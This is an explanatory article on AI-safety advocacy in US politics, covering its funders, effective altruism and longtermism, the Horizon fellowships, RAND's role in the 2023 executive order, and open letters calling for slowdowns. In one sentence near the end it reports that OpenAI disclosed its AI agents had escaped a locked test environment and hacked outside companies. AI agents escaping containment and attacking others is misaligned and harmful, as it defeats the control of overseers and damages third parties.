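# AI-safety advocates in politics and the claim to speak for future generations

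## Who AI-safety advocates are and what they claim

AI-safety advocates are people and organisations that want governments to reduce the risk of severe or catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They brief ministers and legislators, pay for research and staff, publish open letters and, in the United States, spend money on elections. Some argue that ordinary democratic politics is too slow or too poorly informed to deal with the danger. Some add that people not yet born will bear the consequences and have nobody else to speak for them. Critics answer that nobody chose the advocates, and that a small, well-funded circle is passing off its own opinions as the interest of humanity. The dispute is recent, but it raises an old question in democratic theory about when one person may speak, or decide, for others who never asked them to.

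### The people and the money

AI-safety advocates are only some of the people who want to regulate AI. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) divides American AI politics into six camps. Only the "AI Safety" camp starts from the belief that advanced AI could be catastrophic and that the leading developers therefore need binding rules now. The "AI Populists", who draw on teachers' unions and Democratic donors, object to who controls the technology, not to the technology itself. Both camps appear as "pro-safety" in campaign-finance counts, which makes them easy to confuse.

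Within the safety camp, research institutes such as the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy write reports on the risks of the most capable systems. Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, traced the institute's money through another think tank to Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. By October 2023, Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) had spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI models. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, also pays for research into whether AI could threaten humanity. Observer's *How A.I.'s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026) counts him and Moskovitz among technology founders and investors who speed up the industry and also pay to manage its effects.

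Campaign groups such as the Alliance for Secure AI take the argument to politicians and voters. Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms* describes the Alliance's chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, as a longtime strategist for campaigns and super PACs. (A super PAC is a United States political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them.) Protest groups such as PauseAI demonstrate to demand a halt to training more powerful systems.

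Some of the companies that build AI also ask governments to regulate it. According to ABC Color's *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (2026), Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run the rival companies OpenAI and Anthropic, told the United Nations Security Council in September 2026 that no state or company could manage the risks alone, and both backed international safeguards. These executives have inside knowledge of the systems, but they also have a commercial stake in the rules. Opponents of regulation argue that it protects established firms from newcomers.

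The field is small for the attention it gets. In *The Flood*, Leicht counts only a handful of advocacy organisations working on AI-safety policy in Washington. The field could grow quickly, because Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions*, in Transformer, puts those pledges at about $37.8 billion at the company's February 2026 valuation. That is nearly ten times what Coefficient Giving has given away to date. (Transformer discloses that Coefficient is its main funder.) The money may not arrive, though, and may not go to AI safety.

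### Effective altruism and longtermism

Much of the early money came from people in or near effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) dates the movement to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to charity. The movement's early causes included malaria and farm animal welfare. AI became a major focus later, particularly among the movement's longtermists (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*).

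Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority of our time; "strong" longtermists make it *the* key priority. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, set out the standard argument in three steps:

- People in the distant future matter morally, and a life is not worth less merely because it comes later.
- There may be a great many of them. One estimate is 10<sup>14</sup> future people even if humanity never leaves Earth, or about 10,000 for every person now alive. Schmidt and Barrett advise readers to take such figures with a heavy grain of salt.
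- Present actions can predictably change how the future goes, most obviously by preventing extinction.

Advocates often use the wider term "existential risk" to mean a risk of either human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Schmidt and Barrett focus on institutional longtermism, the view that institutions should often be judged in significant part by the effects they are expected to have in the very long term.

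It is easy to conclude from these connections that AI safety is simply effective altruism in practice. A political adviser to President Trump, who does not work for the White House, drew that conclusion in a September 2026 memo that circulated among White House staff. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that the adviser claimed the movement "built the AI-doom pipeline" and accused it of putting "future hypothetical people over the living".

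Anthropic does have some links to effective altruism. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, both deny belonging to the movement, but Transformer notes that Daniela's husband co-founded Open Philanthropy, that Dario signed the Giving What We Can pledge, and that another Anthropic co-founder published a post in 2019 explaining why he identified as an effective altruist.

AI-safety advocacy and effective altruism overlap only in part, and many advocates are neither effective altruists nor longtermists. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, says in Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that global health and development has for many years received much more of the movement's money than AI has. Worry about AI also reaches far outside the movement. In a Politico poll that Forlini cites, 63% of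 Americans said AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and most of them presumably have no connection to longtermism.

The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an article hostile to the movement, makes the stronger accusation that a premeditated campaign lay behind a July 2026 open letter in which 1,300 employees of AI companies called for a slowdown. It points out that two non-profits, Encode AI and Guidelight, helped with the letter, and connects both to effective altruism through past jobs, donations and shared funders. These links are evidence of personal ties and shared funding, but they are poor evidence that anyone gave instructions and no evidence that the 1,300 signatories share a philosophy.

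### Knowledge, urgency and representation

AI-safety advocates and their critics tend to conflate three claims: that advocates know something legislators do not, that there is no time for the usual process, and that advocates speak for people who cannot vote. These claims about knowledge, urgency and representation need different evidence, and a person can accept any one of them while rejecting the other two.

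The most ordinary claim advocates make is that they have relevant knowledge. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, described a 2026 meeting in Washington that he had planned with one member of Congress. About six members came, with questions such as "How much time do we have?" The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes his account in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*. Soares describes an expert briefing. The members asked for it, and they could afterwards have heard from someone who thinks he is wrong.

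Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the software company Palantir and an ally of Trump, compares AI-safety advocates to a Leninist vanguard. According to ABC Color, he argues that they claim privileged knowledge of humanity's probable course and conclude that an enlightened few must restrict everyone else for their own good. This is a fair objection to epistocracy, in which those who know more rule or have extra political power. It is a much weaker objection to a researcher who testifies and then leaves the vote to the legislature.

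Advocates who call for urgent action rely on a forecast of when dangerous systems will arrive and a judgement about how fast institutions can act. They may be right that the systems are dangerous but wrong about when they will arrive. Institutions can sometimes act quickly, as when parliaments pass emergency laws within days. Even a correct forecast is only a reason to decide sooner, and doesn't settle who should decide.

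The representation claim concerns future generations, meaning people who do not yet exist. Children alive today cannot vote, but they can speak, march and complain, so they are a separate case. Schmidt and Barrett observe that future people, unlike most groups, cannot press their own interests through politics or markets. Advocates often also accuse governments of political short-termism, or presentism, meaning that they give near-term benefits more weight than anyone can justify. Someone can accept all of this and still deny that any particular person speaks for future generations. A legislator can weigh the interests of her constituents' great-grandchildren, much as she might weigh those of foreigners, while denying that a lobbyist has authority from them to speak on their behalf.

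### When the argument needs future people

Advocates can make many of their warnings about AI without claiming to speak for future generations. Alexander (2022) made this point to fellow effective altruists in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*. He cited a forecast that gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052, and concluded that for anyone under about 50 the potential victims were "you and everyone you know". Voters can judge a warning about deaths within ten years, and vote on it, without a proxy because it concerns their own lives.

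The economic case for reducing existential risk can also be made without counting future generations. *Carl Shulman on the common-sense case for existential risk work* (2021) starts from the up to $4 million that United States agencies already spend to save one citizen's life. At that rate, the death of all Americans would be a loss of about $1,300 trillion, and a programme that cut the chance of it by one in 100,000 would be worth $13 billion. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that the case for preventing catastrophe therefore does not depend on longtermism. They also think the longtermist argument goes too far for a democracy, because it would have governments reduce existential risk even if that required extreme sacrifices from people now alive.

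Counting future people does change some conclusions, though. Alexander gives the example of a choice between lifting a billion people out of poverty for certain and a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill all 10 billion people on Earth. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives, and someone who counts only the living has no reason to prefer either. Someone who also counts the generations that would never be born will choose the chance to prevent the war. Alexander doubts that choices this neat come up in practice.

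*Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds the same gap with more realistic inputs. The post takes a 40% chance of nuclear war within a century, 5 billion deaths on average, and a cost of $25 billion to remove 1% of the risk. The cost per life saved is then

$$\frac{\$25\text{ billion}}{5\text{ billion} \times 0.01 \times 0.4} = \$1{,}250.$$

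Most such wars would not end humanity's prospects. If preventing them is this cheap, a person who counts only present lives may have no reason to prioritize preventing extinction. The $25 billion figure is a weak point because it is an assumption borrowed from work on pandemics.

MacAskill raised a different difficulty in his reply to Alexander. People who care only about the present generation might decide that the danger from AI is small compared with what well-behaved AI could give them, including vastly longer lives, and want development to go faster. So advocates can argue for safety tests that protect the living without appealing to the unborn, but those who ask the living to give up large benefits for people centuries away have to address who speaks for those people.

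### A member of parliament and a charity

The philosopher Hanna Pitkin defined representation as making people "present again". In politics, this means speaking, advocating or acting on behalf of others, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Political Representation*. In an argument about an asylum bill, for example, a member of parliament speaks for a constituency and the director of a refugee charity speaks for refugees.

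Authorisation is the act by which people give a representative the right to speak or decide for them. The member's constituents did this at an election, whereas no refugee voted for the director.

Representatives are accountable when the people they represent can demand reasons from them and can sanction or remove them. Constituents can question their representative and vote for someone else at the next election. A refugee charity's trustees can dismiss its director and its donors can stop giving, but refugees can do neither. Montanaro, in *Who Elected Oxfam?*, warns that such groups' obligations may shift from the people they claim to represent to their funders. The same worry applies to AI-safety groups that depend on a few large grants.

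Contestability is the ability of people who disagree with a decision to challenge it and get it changed. Opponents of the asylum law can campaign against it, go to court, or elect a parliament that will repeal it. Entrenchment limits those options by making a rule or body harder to change than ordinary law.

The director is what Montanaro calls a self-appointed representative, someone who claims to speak for a group that did not choose them. Her examples include Martin Luther King Jr., Oxfam and the musician Bono. She writes in *The democratic legitimacy of 'self-appointed' representatives* that most standard accounts consider such activity non-democratic, whatever good it achieves, because it lacks formal authorisation and accountability. Montanaro is less severe, since elections leave some people out and a self-appointed speaker can get a hearing for people whom a policy affects but who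 have no political weight. Unlike refugees, who can tell a journalist that a charity has misunderstood them, people who do not yet exist cannot reply, and theorists disagree about whether anything could stand in for their reply.

### Influence and authority

The charity needs no mandate to lobby. Like any lobby, it may seek influence by offering arguments and information, which the minister is free to ignore. Authority is the power to make or block decisions that bind other people, such as a vote in the legislature or a veto over its bills, and it does require a mandate. That mandate normally comes from an election or from appointment by people who won one, though some theorists would also accept selection by lot. Citizens' assemblies choose members by lot to hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations, but they usually have no authority.

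The World Bank gave Oxfam a hearing when it included it in talks on debt relief as a representative of the world's poor, but the poor had not authorised Oxfam to speak for them. The philosopher Wendy Salkin calls this process "audience conferral". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she insists that it brings the power to influence an audience but is not a form of authorisation. By the same reasoning, a committee that invites an AI-safety researcher to speak for future generations gives the researcher its attention, but no authority from those generations.

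To judge a case, one can ask who authorised the speaker, who can hold the speaker to account, and whether those who disagree can contest and reverse the result. A lobby needs no authorisation and little accountability as long as its opponents can undo what it wins. A body with the power to bind others needs good answers to all three questions. The hard cases are in between, since lobbyists sometimes supply the wording of a law, and a private funder can pay for the specialist who advises a legislator, as the Horizon fellowships did in Washington.

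## Fellows and think tanks in Washington, 2022 to 2024

Between 2022 and 2024, donors worried about AI risk paid specialists to work in congressional offices and federal agencies. They also funded think tanks whose researchers advised the same offices and agencies. Both practices are common in Washington, but this funding drew attention because so much of it came from one grant-maker, Open Philanthropy, and because some of the people it supported were close to the drafting of AI policy.

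### From grant to placement

In 2022, Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of what became the Horizon fellows. That was less than 1% of the $330 million or more that, as Matsakis reported, it had spent on AI risk by October 2023. Research organisations received much larger sums. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, which came out the same month, listed these among others:

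| Recipient | Amount | Date | Role in AI policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Georgetown University | $55 million, then $42 million | Before its 2019 launch; 2021 | Its experts testify to Congress on AI |
| Center for AI Safety | $5.2 million | Late 2022 | Organised the May 2023 letter on the risk of extinction from AI |
| RAND Corporation | $5.5 million | April 2023 | Research on risks from advanced AI |
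| RAND Corporation | $10 million | May 2023 | Research on biosecurity |

The fellowship's founders first ran it as consultants to Open Philanthropy, then set up a separate non-profit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which could pay fellows directly. Open Philanthropy spokesperson Mike Levine told Politico that the funder had taken no active part in screening, training or placing fellows, even during the consulting period. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder and executive director, said the institute now operated independently, but did not answer when asked how much of its money still came from Open Philanthropy.

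Horizon depended on the same donors, though it may well have run its own affairs. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Good Ventures, another foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which passes on money from wealthy people in the technology industry, has given it millions more.

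Both organisations say they do not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. An Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 makes this a little less clear, saying that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Applicants may still self-select, since an effective altruism website lists the *2026 Horizon Fellowship* under "Global catastrophic risks", where people already worried about such risks will find it. Horizon also recruits through ordinary university careers pages.

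Successful applicants go through three phases, which Horizon described to The Chronicle of Philanthropy:

1. Horizon trains them part-time for about ten weeks, mostly online, in how the policy world works and how to write for policymakers.
2. Fellows and possible hosts interview each other. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) explains that fellows decide which hosts to pursue, while Horizon makes introductions, comments on applications and helps with interview preparation.
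3. The fellow starts work. The Horizon Institute for Public Service pays the salary and benefits, and the host supervises and directs the work.

Horizon therefore chooses who is in the pool, but it cannot place anyone in an office that doesn't want them. Still, a free specialist is attractive to an office with a fixed staff budget. The programme has grown since the first cohort, and by early 2026 it had placed more than 80 fellows, according to the Horizon Institute for Public Service's job notice *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)*. The institute now offers one to two years of funding.

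### What the fellows could and could not decide

By October 2023, more than a dozen fellows were working on AI. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had three main lieutenants on AI legislation: Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal, who was preparing a plan to license advanced AI, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. Current and former fellows also worked at the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee, the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and think tanks including RAND and CSET.

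The Washington Examiner later counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and also listed the Commerce Department, the White House and the conservative Heritage Foundation as hosts. That spread makes it hard to call the programme partisan. It is weaker evidence of whether the fellows disagreed about AI, but a source close to Horizon told the newspaper that they did, and that some had published essays against the apocalyptic arguments.

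Fellows could write drafts, explain the technology and sit in on meetings, but they could not vote, introduce bills or sign regulations. Open Philanthropy said on its web page that they would be involved in "drafting legislation" and "educating members and colleagues". Photographs from a closed Senate forum on AI in September 2023 show at least two fellows in the room.

Politico asked the offices what their fellows did. Heinrich's spokesperson said the senator decided policy and senior aides always supervised the fellow. Young's office said its fellow specialised in biosecurity and had little to do with AI. An aide at the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow, whom the committee had since hired, had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act. Blumenthal's spokesperson said the senator made his own decisions, but would not say whether the fellow was helping with the licensing plan.

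These answers establish that elected members kept the final say, but not how much the fellows influenced what reached the members. An aide who writes the first draft, or suggests which experts to call, can narrow the options before the senator sees them. Permanent staff can do the same, but an outside organisation does not usually pay their wages.

### RAND and the 2023 executive order

RAND, a large research organisation that does much of its work for the United States government, was more directly involved in AI policy. Its chief executive, Jason Matheny, had founded CSET and then worked on technology policy in the Biden White House. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND two grants, totalling $15.5 million, for Matheny to spend at his discretion. That September he also joined the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic.

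In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND scientist who had worked with Matheny in the White House, emailed a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI to members of the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic group. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. He added that it was "not a RAND report" and asked recipients to keep it and his name off the public internet. RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, explained that the document was not yet final.

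But much of RAND's advice was public. Matheny was a witness at a hearing on 22 June (House Science Committee, 2023) and recommended licensing in the Washington Post. Alstott testified to a Senate subcommittee in September. Senator Mitt Romney said afterwards that testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Section 4 required companies to report to the government on the training and safety testing of certain powerful models, and directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to develop safety standards. Accounts of RAND's part in it differ:

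- Matheny told an internal meeting that month that RAND's analyses had "informed" an executive action expected the following week, according to the Washington Examiner.
- RAND's spokesperson described the contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions.
- Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts, particularly for Section 4. Senator Ted Cruz quoted that report in a letter to Matheny, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published.
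- RAND later told Fox News that Matheny himself had "no role" in crafting the order.

The last statement is compatible with the others, since RAND's staff could have written text without their chief executive. All sides therefore agree that RAND advised the White House, but they dispute how much of the order it wrote. Cruz also pointed out that the order contained all six recommendations from Alstott's September testimony. This overlap is weaker evidence than the reported drafts, because the White House could have reached the same conclusions independently or taken them from a public hearing.

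The prospect of a federal AI-safety grant to RAND also drew questions from Congress. In December 2023 the House Science Committee wrote to NIST about how it was carrying out its new duties. DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND's influence on AI safety body* (2023) described the letter as a warning about research from groups like RAND. In September 2024 Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, asked RAND to explain its role in the order and to list every federal grant or contract since January 2021 that concerned AI or misinformation.

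Some of the claims in Cruz's letter are weak. He called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI, but its money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna. He also described $16 million in grants as funding for research on advanced AI, although about two-thirds of the sum in Politico's account was for biosecurity.

### Hidden influence, present harms and the large AI firms

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who had co-written the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, feared that Open Philanthropy would move Congress towards its preferred policies without lawmakers noticing the conflicts of interest. "It's all kind of hidden," he told Politico. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought the use of Horizon looked like an attempt to hide the source of the fellows' support,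 and he asked for full disclosure.

"Hidden" is too strong a word for the fellowship as a whole, because Horizon named its fellows and their hosts on its website, which Politico used to trace them. But Open Philanthropy would not say how much it had spent on fellows since the initial grant, and a voter in New Mexico had no obvious way to learn who was paying Heinrich's adviser. Disclosure was also poor in the executive branch. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets universities and non-profits lend employees to federal agencies, and the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin* notes that agencies need not report these loans to the government's personnel office.

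Horizon and Open Philanthropy replied that other groups, including TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also pay for technology fellows in Congress. The Senate Commerce Committee's aide likewise pointed to a long history of such programmes. That history shows that Horizon did not invent the practice, but it is a poor answer to Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, who argued that no congressional fellow should work on issues in which the fellow's funder has a policy interest. His rule would restrict many other programmes too, and an office that followed it might lose the only person on its staff who understood the subject. Zwetsloot said he would rather see permanent in-house experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists could not overpower Congress.

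Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, also criticized the focus on existential danger, saying it would draw lawmakers' attention away from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Venkatasubramanian thought Congress might focus on technology briefly and then stop. Hiday answered that analysts could discuss catastrophic risks and other effects at the same time.

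The Biden order gives Hiday some support. Its text (Federal Register, 2023) sets out eight guiding principles, which cover workers' interests, civil rights and privacy as well as safety. The text cannot show whether the protections for workers, civil rights and privacy would have been stronger without the advocates of catastrophic-risk policy. Civil rights groups had access to Congress and held their own briefing there in September 2023, but Raji thought they were badly outmatched in money and organisation. Critics also complain that the same funders shape existential-risk research.

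Cruz, by contrast, attacked RAND for taking too much interest in misinformation, one of the harms that Raji thought the network would push aside.

The charge of commercial benefit rests on close financial and personal ties between Open Philanthropy and AI companies. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, a senior officer at Open Philanthropy, sat on Anthropic's board. Stretton concluded that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress". Raji argued that licensing would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic because only a few companies could cope with it.

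Levine said the OpenAI grant was for safety work and bought no equity, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic into philanthropy, and in 2025 he transferred his stake, by then reportedly worth $500 million, to his charity. These steps weaken the claim that he wanted to enrich himself, but they do not remove Stretton's concern about funders with policy goals, since a donor can care as much about policy as about profit.

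Levine also argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden the richest companies and spare start-ups, which build less dangerous systems. He and Raji may both be right. Start-ups that build modest tools would be exempt, but one trying to compete with OpenAI at the frontier would face compliance costs that OpenAI could more easily afford. OpenAI's Sam Altman had urged Congress to adopt licensing, while Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed it because it "looks like picking winners". Their disagreement makes it difficult to treat licensing as the shared agenda of the firms connected to Open Philanthropy.

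### Evidence that the fellows changed policy

The published evidence shows that Horizon fellows worked on AI policy, but not that any office would have made a different decision without them. Neither Politico nor the Washington Examiner identifies a clause that a fellow wrote.

The most specific evidence comes from Horizon's profiles of its alumni. According to one, a fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee did work "supporting export controls". Another fellow, at the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, researched whether export controls could reduce combined AI and biological risks. Many effective altruists favour limits on selling advanced chips to China, but so do many national security hawks. Horizon also has a reason to present its alumni as influential.

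It is similarly hard to tell whether a fellow influenced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign buyers of the most advanced chips. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced it in August 2025, and legislators later added it to the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. His office did not answer when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. While the fellow was there, Banks's office also wrote joint letters with the office of Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, about the chipmaker Nvidia's dealings with China. A senator with that interest might have introduced the same bill without a fellow's help, though perhaps less well drafted.

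Offices that already care about AI are the most likely to want an AI fellow, so simply comparing hosts with other offices would exaggerate the programme's effect. A better test would compare hosts with offices that sought a fellow but didn't get one, and would examine dated drafts and the positions each office held beforehand. Timing also makes the effect hard to isolate, because the first fellows arrived around the time ChatGPT made AI a major subject in Congress, which would have happened without Horizon.

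The case for RAND's influence is stronger, because its spokesperson acknowledged that it made recommendations for the executive order and the press reported that it wrote drafts. Since those drafts came from think-tank employees, they are evidence that the wider funding network influenced policy, but not that the fellows in Congress did. The order also did not create the licensing system that Alstott had proposed to congressional staff in April.

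### Repeal and renewed scrutiny

President Trump revoked the Biden order when he returned to office in January 2025. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* describes Trump's order of 23 January as an instruction to end the Biden administration's measures on advanced AI. According to the text reproduced by CustomsMobile, officials had to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order. In November 2025, Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving.

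In July 2024, Cruz asked four agencies, including the Commerce Department and the Federal Trade Commission, about AI staff on outside payrolls. Axios also reported the inquiry in *Ted Cruz probes tech money funding Biden AI staff* (2024). Cruz's letter to the National Science Foundation, on the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) website, cites Politico's investigation of the fellows. Later that year he asked the Justice Department to examine whether foreign groups had broken lobbying-registration rules. The committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024) names the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British non-profit, as his main example.

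The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (April 2026) describes how Ben Buchanan, a CSET researcher, came to work on AI in the Biden White House. Matheny hired him under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. Georgetown University kept paying his salary and the federal government reimbursed the university each month, so taxpayers, not Open Philanthropy, bore the cost of his White House work. Buchanan said he had followed all ethics rules and had answered only to the president and senior White House staff. He added that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

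Trump administration officials made a broader accusation of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to serve itself. In late 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of this. According to Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI*, he believed the company was presenting itself as the champion of regulation to win rules that would hold back newcomers. Roytburg (2025) reports that he also blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion campaign by a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist donors, and named Moskovitz.

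By September 2026 the attack had become common in the administration. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused effective altruists of "sanctimonious rhetoric", and his department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", as Forlini recounts. That same month, Crozier (2026) reported in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* that Anthropic's allies were backing organisations that warn about AI.

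Sacks is right that a company can gain from rules it claims to support for the public good. Anthropic also has more money for politics than any fellowship. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies and their leading investors and executives, including Anthropic, have given over $180 million to political groups ahead of the 2026 midterms. But a motive to seek favourable rules is not evidence that the warnings are insincere or false. To show regulatory capture, a critic has to identify a rule, explain how it helps the company more than its rivals, and show that the company's influence produced it.

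Zvi Mowshowitz replies that AI companies, especially Anthropic, discourage their own staff from talking about existential risk, and that they would not do this if they were using fear to seek regulatory capture. His argument weakens the idea that alarm is a marketing campaign. It is less persuasive against a subtler form of capture, since a company could want strict rules and also want to control what its employees say about them.

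*AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), published by the Revolving Door Project, a group critical of the administration, notes that Sacks himself co-founded an investment firm with stakes in AI companies. His investments do not refute his argument about Anthropic, but they raise the same question of whether a temporary official's private interests affect his advice.

### Authorisation, accountability and reversal

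Voters did not choose the Horizon fellows or RAND's researchers, and neither group claimed otherwise. Any authority behind their work came from the officials who used it. A senator decided whether to introduce a fellow's draft, and Biden decided whether to sign an order that contained RAND's suggestions. The arrangement is therefore acceptable in terms of authorisation as long as the official really decides. It would become doubtful if an office lacked the expertise to tell a good draft from a bad one. Supporters and critics of the network both told Politico that Congress was badly short of such expertise.

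Accountability was weaker. A host could end a placement and voters could remove the host, but Horizon paid the wages and its donors could withdraw the money. A fellow who hoped for a career in the same field had reason to stay on good terms with all of them, even if nobody gave improper instructions. Congress could reduce the problem by publishing each fellow's funder next to the fellow's duties, and by requiring agencies to report borrowed staff. Stretton's ban on work in the funder's area of interest would go further but lose more expertise.

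Opponents could undo the results, and largely did. In April 2024 a RAND paper on generative AI warned that a new president could overturn the Biden order, and recommended that Congress consider more permanent legislation. Trump revoked the order nine months later. His administration also rescinded a Biden-era rule restricting chip exports, although Anthropic had urged it to keep the controls. Staff appointments are harder to reverse than orders. Several fellows moved into permanent government jobs after their private funding ended and may advise officials for decades, but as ordinary public employees whom the government pays and can dismiss.

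## The argument that legislatures are too slow and too poorly informed

While the Horizon fellows worked inside government offices, other advocates went to the public with open letters and essays about the speed of AI development. Most of the signatories wanted elected politicians to act, though critics sometimes read these appeals as attempts to bypass them. But two recurring claims in the debate, that legislatures act too slowly and that they know too little about AI, could also be used to justify taking decisions away from them.

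### Open letters from 2023 to 2025

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter to AI laboratories. The signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. They asked the laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. No leading laboratory stopped. The signatories appealed to companies first, but they also wrote that society must not leave such decisions to "unelected tech leaders".

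In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and many academics signed it. The statement contained no request to anyone in particular, and a legislator who agreed with it could have voted for almost any AI bill or for none.

The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, another project of the Future of Life Institute, was more specific. Its signatories wanted to prohibit the development of superintelligence, defined as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, until most scientists agreed that developers would keep it safe and under control and the public strongly supported going ahead. Besides the three people in its title, Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor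 call for superintelligence ban* lists Prince Harry, the conservative commentator Glenn Beck and the former national security adviser Susan Rice as signatories. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted five Nobel laureates among the signatories and called them the broadest group ever to back an open letter on AI safety. The Future of Life Institute has counted more than 70,000 signatures.

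Only governments could enforce such a prohibition, so the signatories could hardly have meant to do without them. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose one version, a treaty that halts dangerous advances and preserves access to current, safe applications.

The second condition, public buy-in, also answers part of the democratic objection. In the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the organisers complain that companies are developing the technology without "broad public consent". But the statement doesn't specify who would decide that the public had bought in, and a referendum, a legislative vote and an opinion poll could produce different results.

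### Requests from inside the companies in 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter that the Stanford Review later blamed on effective altruists. The copy of the launch-day list that akrolsmir saved on GitHub (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026) has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Anonymity may have protected people who feared for their jobs, but it also prevented anyone from asking them about their reasons or financial interests.

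The signatories asked the United States government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They did not call for a stop or a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. They went to the government on the grounds that no company or country can slow down alone. Each company might prefer that all of them slow down, but one that did so alone would lose ground to the others.

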